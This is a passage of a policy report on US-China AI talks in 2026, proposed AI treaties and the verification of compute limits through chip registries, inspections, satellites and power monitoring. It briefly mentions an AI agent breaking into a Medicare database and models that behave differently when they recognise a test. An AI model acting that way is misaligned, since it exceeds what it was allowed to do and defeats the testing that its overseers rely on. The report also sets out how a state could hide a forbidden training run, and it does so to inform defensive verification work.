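The two countries that matter most have no treaty on AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Chip export controls were off the table, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within that month's trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports. (Officials from the two countries had in fact met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.)

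During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents.

The United States and China both say they agreed to hold a dialogue, but they use different names for the technology it covers. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

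The United States and China also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed in October that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

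#### What would count as an incident

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly which incidents the U.S.-China channel is for or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

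A government can't warn another country about an AI incident until it learns of the incident itself, so international warnings can't be faster than domestic reporting. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese health database the way OpenAI's agent broke into Medicare's, the company might again not notice for weeks. Congress has also passed no law requiring developers to report such incidents to the federal government.

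A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963, the usual comparison, was set up just after the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments wanted it to work.

#### What November produced

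On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that he had suggested future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond states.

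Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation.

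In the account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account mentions neither the military pledge nor the guardrails, so China has not committed itself to Bessent's wording there. Such summaries leave a lot out, however, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent invented the pledge. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

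Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes a working session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a definition of an incident. The meeting therefore seems to have produced a principle but no published text. Biden and Xi set a precedent for the principle in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, so it would be much harder to check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

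Some specialists had expected little more. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the best near-term outcome would be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wanted technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution valued official talks because they give people on the Chinese side permission to engage. Such contacts could do real good in an assurance game by changing what each side expects of the other, but they would do very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

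### The terms of a possible treaty

Bengio's 2023 programme included a worldwide treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. That year he also contributed to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023), which compares four kinds of body:

- A commission on frontier AI would establish a scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
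- A governance organisation would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A collaborative of governments and companies would develop advanced AI and give its members access.
- A safety project would bring leading researchers together and supply them with computing power and models.

The UN's new panel is similar to the commission. Nothing like the governance organisation exists, and it is the body most relevant to an AI race.

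The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). It is written as a treaty, with articles on training, chips, research, inspections and withdrawal.

#### Scope

Bengio would let companies keep developing powerful AI under common minimum standards, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would stop them. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring from 10^22. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, which falls just below California's threshold, would exceed MIRI's limit almost a hundredfold. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, to stop better algorithms from undermining the compute limit. Governments would therefore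 have to police research as well as data centres.

Proposals from 2026 are mostly more modest. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, consulted people on both sides after the September summit. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests starting with a shared classification of risks, because rules are hard to write while the two countries mean different things by "major risk". It then proposes rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to do so. Chan would start even more cautiously, with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

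Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), thinks China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the talks closer to Bengio's minimum standards. Each country could enforce these duties on its own companies without an international licensing office.

According to ABC News, Amodei wrote in his September essay on slowing frontier development that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei's position is coherent if a lead gives the United States something to bargain with, but China might understandably read it as an invitation to accept second place.

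#### Membership

A treaty open to every country has more legitimacy, but each additional government can slow the negotiations. MIRI therefore proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China, and expects others to join. The two could probably agree faster than 193 states, though smaller countries might reasonably object to rules written by the countries that created the danger. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice.

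A treaty that excluded China would make little sense now. The best Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate cited by China Daily. Benchmarks can understate the gap because the best models all score near the top of the scale. But even if the gap were much larger, a Chinese developer could still cross a dangerous threshold some months after an American one.

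Other governments may also try to act without waiting for Washington. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has suggested that California could build trust and a framework with China first, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The Constitution forbids US states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to their other agreements with foreign powers, so California could exchange information with China or copy its rules but could not make a binding agreement on its own.

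#### Benefits for members and penalties for holdouts

States join treaties more readily when membership benefits them. Ho and colleagues' proposed collaborative would offer members access to advanced AI, which could attract countries that can't build their own. They recognise that spreading a powerful technology also gives more people the means to misuse it. To reduce this risk, members could share finished services, such as medical tools, and keep the underlying model weights in a few secure places.

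States could enforce an agreement through trade restrictions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies whether each country's regulation meets common standards. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised AI hardware. In civil aviation, an international body similarly audits national regulators, and American authorities can restrict flights by airlines from countries with inadequate oversight.

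Trade penalties would put strong pressure on a small country but much less on China or the United States, which have large home markets and many trading partners that depend on them. MIRI's draft also bars members from supplying AI chips to outsiders. In extreme cases it allows members to disrupt a dangerous project themselves, with force as a last resort. But a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, and carrying it out could lead to nuclear war. For the two most important members, the main penalty would probably be that the other side starts racing again. That would be a good deterrent in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but a poor one in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

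#### Withdrawal and revision

Most arms treaties let a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. That is very short for AI, because a state could finish most of a frontier training run in that time. MIRI's draft agreement requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help show that it won't be able to build dangerous systems after it leaves. A government that wants to leave so that it can build such systems is unlikely to cooperate, but its refusal would at least warn the other members.

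A treaty also has to change as the technology does. If national parliaments must ratify every new compute threshold, the thresholds will usually be out of date. An expert body could adjust them more quickly, but a government that has agreed to a limit may not agree to let foreign experts tighten it.

### What the precedents offer

#### Nuclear weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. About 190 states belong. Many that could have built a bomb never did, though this is partly because of alliances and security guarantees.

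India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. An AI agency with the same design would have to report American or Chinese violations to the Council, where both countries have a veto.

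The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a few states keep nuclear weapons because the world seemed able to survive deterrence between them. A treaty to prevent loss of control of AI could not safely make such exceptions, since a state can't deter a system that its own developers have lost control of. A few exceptions might be tolerable in a treaty against misuse. Timing is another problem, since the nuclear treaty only took effect in 1970, 25 years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

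#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI in one respect, because it regulates a large civilian industry whose products have harmless uses. Companies declare certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit commercial plants under rules that protect trade secrets. The convention bars members from selling some of these chemicals to states outside it. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles of chemical weapons.

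Enforcement of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been weaker. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none ever has, partly for fear of retaliation or of finding nothing. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, and investigators later found that its forces had gone on using chemical weapons. The other members eventually suspended its voting rights. Enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention is even weaker because it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

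#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three. Every UN member state has joined. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and later set up a fund to pay their costs. Members can also vote to tighten the reduction schedule for chemicals already covered, and the result binds all members without new ratifications. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower its compute thresholds.

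The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven states, together responsible for two thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled, had ratified it. A government could therefore commit itself without fear of being the only one to show restraint. Such a clause suits an assurance game, in which each state is willing to cooperate if enough others do. An AI agreement could similarly wait to take effect until states with most of the world's AI chips, including the United States and China, had joined. But such a clause can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

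Much of what made the ozone treaty work doesn't apply to AI. Industry developed substitutes for the banned chemicals fairly quickly, whereas nothing obviously replaces the most capable AI. Cheating was also slow to do harm and left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had risen again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to look for chips and electricity use instead. They would also have to find the run sooner, because a few years' delay would be too long if it had produced a system that nobody could control.

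### The sceptics' case

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and is now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, does not consider arms control a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thinks that the two countries see the risks too differently and that negotiators lack the data they need. He prefers to work on standards, principles and guidelines. His point about perceptions matches the game above, in which both governments would accept an agreement if they put the risk at 5%, but no agreement is reached if one of them puts it at 1%.

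Other sceptics doubt the motives on both sides. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI as a way to compete globally, which makes forceful joint action very difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump told his Shenzhen audience that he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that the United States intends to race.

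Kratsios's objection is about how much power an international body would have. A body strong enough to stop any country from building dangerous AI would need access to the world's most sensitive laboratories, and a country that distrusted the body's leaders would have few ways to resist it. This is a serious argument against MIRI's treaty but a weak one against an incident channel or shared testing methods, which leave every decision with national governments.

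A failed agreement could also be worse than none. If one side complied and the other cheated successfully, the side that complied would end up in the worst cell of both tables. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such cheating can happen on a large scale and for many years. Supporters of a treaty can reply that a race could also end badly, and that they would phase in restraint as inspections prove reliable.

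Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi "do not need to go that far". In her view, they only needed to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give officials room to work together. The two leaders have now more or less acknowledged this. Lewis's complaint about missing data is harder to address. Cold War negotiators could count missiles, but the nearest equivalent for AI is the number of advanced chips and what they are computing.

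## Controlling chips and verifying compliance

Advanced chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily count, because chips are bulky, expensive and need a lot of electricity. Data costs almost nothing to copy, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, has to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A chip like Nvidia's H100 might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, less than half its theoretical maximum. It uses about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling.

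Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

Power needed: 32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion, and the site would use more electricity than 35,000 American homes.

Very few companies can make such chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

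A government can try to deny chips to a rival, or several governments can track chips to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. Both approaches give governments more control over training AI models than over using them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that people can copy a trained model's weights without anyone noticing and run them on consumer hardware.

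### Export controls

The United States has required licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed the rule for Nvidia's H200 and began considering each sale on its merits instead of normally refusing it. The department tightened its limits again in mid-November but was still allowing H200 sales case by case in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

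Congressional leaders want to take away some of this discretion and have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, about as long as a chip generation lasts. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. The Match Act aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Congress still had to vote on the package.

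#### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Huang said the company cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

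Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The hearing is strong evidence that chips are smuggled, but it doesn't show how many. It also shows a weakness in the controls, because an exporter can check a buyer's papers before a sale but needs some other way to find out where the chips are a year later.

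#### Location checks

One way is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light.

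However, someone could extract the chip's secret key and answer from a different computer, or avoid answering by disconnecting the chip from the internet. A missing reply is at least a reason to investigate. The technology is fairly close to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers, though smugglers would not install it.

#### Customer checks by cloud providers

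A chip can also be where its owner says it is and still be used remotely by someone the controls are meant to exclude, because only data has to cross a border. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

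Cloud providers could deal with this by checking customers as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. A provider could hardly overlook the run in the example, since renting 32,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million.

A customer could avoid detection by using a shell company or by splitting the work among providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting the work to the way money launderers divide a deposit to keep each part below the reporting threshold. If ten providers each host a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run, each sees only 10^25 FLOP and may have nothing to report. They would have to share information to detect the full run, which competitors don't usually do. Identity checks need no new technology,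 so the main things missing are a legal duty and a place to combine the reports.

#### The computing gap and its costs

Estimates from Epoch AI suggest that China has far fewer chips than the United States. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or between 5% and 6%. That count excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it may miss smuggled ones. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

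The gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips, as the Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of benchmark scores showed. Export controls seem to limit the number of models China can train and the number of users it can serve more than the quality of its best model.

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. But China made chip self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015, well before the controls, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed. The controls have probably sped up an effort that would have happened anyway. Controls on chipmaking machines may do more to slow that effort than controls on chips, because Huawei can't replace Nvidia without factories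 that can make enough good chips.

The damage to trust matters more for an international agreement. After years of cutting off China's supply of chips, the United States would have to convince Chinese officials that a chip registry isn't a list of targets for the next round of controls. Chinese self-sufficiency would also make compliance harder to verify, since inspectors could no longer find nearly every new chip by watching TSMC.

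Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that country-wide bans block harmless uses of chips as well as military ones. If the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it could sell more of them and forbid only the dangerous uses. China would have to accept the checks, and it would have more reason to do so if it could not get the chips otherwise.

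### Checking an agreement, layer by layer

Shavit's 2023 paper proposes an early scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a small piece of evidence about what it was training. Its owner would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the records. A registry of chip owners would stop anyone from building up a secret stock of chips. Later papers add other methods and cover in more detail how a government might cheat.

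#### Declarations and chip registries

Companies and governments would first declare how many chips they own, where the chips are and what they are used for. Inspectors could then compare these declarations with other evidence to find violations, which the declarations alone would not reveal.

To check that the list is complete, Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory to its final owner and recording every resale or loss. He counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips at the required level. If a batch disappeared on the way, the last company to hold it would be responsible.

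This would work much better for new chips than for those already sold. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, though around a million might remain unaccounted for. The run in the example would need about 3% of that million.

Registries are among the measures closest to ready because, as Shavit notes, they would extend existing supply-chain checks, such as those used to enforce export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a further step in which companies would document how they transfer and store components along the supply chain. A registry would need an authority that both sides trust to maintain and check it, and smugglers have shown that paperwork alone is not enough.

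#### Inspections

Inspectors don't have to examine every declared chip. If a share q of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, the number they must sample to have a chance p of finding at least one is roughly

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose a country declares one million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, for a training run. Inspectors need to check only 71 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run, provided each chip involved carries evidence of it. Smaller runs require far more checks. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million faster chips would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

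An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read its saved evidence and look for signs of tampering. A government that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could send the sampled chips to a neutral site. It could cheat by falsifying the evidence on the chips or by using chips that it never declared. A random sample of the register can't find undeclared chips, so inspectors also need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. States have long experience of inspections under nuclear treaties, but today's AI chips do not save the evidence that Shavit's inspectors would look for, so an inspector could currently confirm that a chip exists but not how it has been used.

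#### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so data centres above about 10 MW have cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of their size. A classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW.

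A data centre with about 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. Drones and aircraft record more detail, but still only of the outside, and a government can keep them out of its airspace.

Electricity records can reveal some sites that satellites miss, if utilities cooperate. Training uses nearly constant power day and night, whereas most shops and offices use much less at night. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds that even a 16-chip site uses about 20 times as much power as an average home, too much to hide on a household meter. A site behind a factory's meter is harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit suspicious businesses. Parshall estimates that this would often take around 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, about as many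 as the country's workplace safety regulator carries out.

Governments can also hide large data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a 100,000-chip cluster on the seabed that uses about 150 MW. Power and cooling would be manageable, but training clusters need constant repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider a site that is underground or disguised as a factory more likely. A cheating government could, for example, put the chips next to an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of power around the clock.

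Satellite monitoring is ready for use on large, undisguised sites, but Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement to other methods because a determined government can get around it. It also can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

#### Devices on the chips

Features inside a chip could record what it does. In Shavit's scheme, built-in software would pause each chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store a hash of them, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the weights. The inspector would keep the hash to check the weights that the developer saves.

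Many chips already have some of the necessary features. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their secrets. AISI used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

The same features have a poor record against hackers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in certain security technologies from Intel and AMD. A government with physical control of its chips would have more time and money than most of those researchers. Fixing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

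A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it regularly receives permission, which would allow enforcement as well as verification. But whoever controls the permission could shut down another country's data centres, and no major power is likely to accept that. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve such a shutdown.

#### Devices beside the chips

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can inspect their designs and technicians can add them to chips already in use. A network tap records a sample of the data moving between chips or in and out of the building, which inspectors can compare with the work the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that stores hashes of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that the owner has to account for the traffic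 later. The design is still schematic. The most thorough taps would sit between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware.

Sensors can instead measure how much electricity the chips use. If the declared work should have kept them busy for 60 hours but the meters show 90 hours of use, the declaration is incomplete. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this method on an Nvidia H200, using episodes of training hidden in work declared as serving users.

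A developer could hide small jobs within the sensors' margin of error. If inspectors could miss 5% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, its owner could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips, enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. Most of these devices need years of development and testing against people trying to fool them.

Until better verification methods are ready, a treaty could require turning off any chips whose use inspectors can't check well enough. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes this approach and would have someone confirm that the chips stay off. This is simple and probably reliable, but it could shut down useful services along with forbidden training.

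#### Re-running declared work

An inspector can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating small parts of the run. The developer keeps the training data, the settings and versions of the model saved during training. The inspector picks a saved version, runs the next few training steps again and checks that the result matches the next saved version. To protect the developer's secrets, the inspector does this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

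This can expose a false account of what a chip did. For example, a developer might try to hide one long training run by declaring it as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights produced by a known random procedure, so that an inspector could see that the later runs started from weights that were already trained.

The main difficulty is that repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same answer. Chips round numbers differently, and the differences grow during training. If inspectors accept results that are only close, a developer may be able to fabricate a record that passes. Researchers have already fooled early versions of the test.

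Researchers have made more progress on checking the answers a finished model gives to users. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's outputs down to the last bit on four types of Nvidia chip. Inspectors could then treat any difference as suspicious instead of attributing it to rounding, but they still couldn't check chips that the owner had hidden.

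#### Human sources

Even a secret training run involves people who know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built the data centres and installed the chips.

Inspectors could meet employees regularly, offer rewards for information and ask several people the same questions to see whether their answers match. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or intercept messages without permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors.

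These methods could start sooner than most of the technical ones, and they apply to almost any kind of cheating. It is hard to predict how well they would work, because a government could tell only a small, loyal group about the cheating and threaten anyone who talked. Automated AI research would make this easier by reducing the number of people a project needs, although it would still need some, such as building maintenance staff.

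### How a hidden training run could escape

A government that wants to hide the 10^26 FLOP run can keep it in one place, divide it among several sites or wait for better algorithms. The table assumes that the run still takes 90 days and that dividing it doesn't reduce efficiency.

| How the run is done | Chips per site | Power per site | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 32,000 | 45 MW | Large cooling plant, constant heavy power use |
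| Five sites | 6,400 | 9 MW | Cooling plants, but just below the size at which satellites are reliable |
| 50 sites | 640 | 0.9 MW | Buildings that look like small hospitals or hotels |
| 2,000 sites | 16 | 22 kW | Almost nothing outside, but too much power for a home |
| One site, algorithms ten times as efficient | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | A mid-sized commercial building with a lot of cooling |
| Ten sites, algorithms ten times as efficient | 320 | 0.45 MW | A few containers or a small commercial building |

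If a training run stays in one place and nobody disguises it, satellites should find the site. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, so inspectors could realistically visit them all. But power use alone wouldn't prove that anyone was training a model, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

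Patience helps the cheater too. If the run takes a year instead of 90 days, it needs only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW.

Dividing the run between sites slows communication. Chips in a data centre constantly exchange model updates over very fast connections, but sending one full copy of a 400-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, over a 100-megabit internet connection would take almost 18 hours. Newer training methods let each site work alone for longer before sharing its results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a much larger run, with 16 chips per site and ordinary internet connections, which a regulator tries to detect from internet traffic, electricity and water use, and satellite and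 thermal images.

Two thousand small sites would also be a lot of work to run. At the rate Meta experienced, 32,000 chips would have almost 1,400 unexpected interruptions in 90 days. Software could deal with many of them, but technicians would have to visit some of the sites. The cheater would need to rent buildings, deliver chips and pay people in hundreds of places, which gives informants many chances to notice. Dividing the run therefore helps hide it from satellites but makes human sources and electricity records more useful. It doesn't reduce the number of chips, so a good registry makes a divided run as easy to detect as one at a single site.

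A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worse for inspectors, because a training run then needs fewer chips, less power and fewer people. By Epoch's 2024 estimate, algorithms improve that much in a little over two years. A run that used to take 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25, so it would be legal under a treaty that still had a limit of 10^26. If members lowered the limit to match, they would have to find a 4.5 MW site instead of a 45 MW one.

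Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as the necessary amount of compute falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones stay feasible for longer. A government that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 40% at hidden ones, the real detection rate is about 40%. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a cheater gains 4, the penalty would have to be worth more than 10 to deter cheating. In the assurance game, a 40% chance of discovery may be enough.

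The strictest AI treaties are therefore the hardest to verify. With the same chips, a 90-day run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 320 chips and 0.45 MW. A treaty that covered only the largest runs, which use hundreds of megawatts, could start with satellites, chip records, site visits and informants while engineers develop the other verification methods. Baker and colleagues doubt that any such system could keep a given ability out of everyone's reach indefinitely, since chips and algorithms keep improving. They think it would be useful for giving governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

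## Public funding of open safety research

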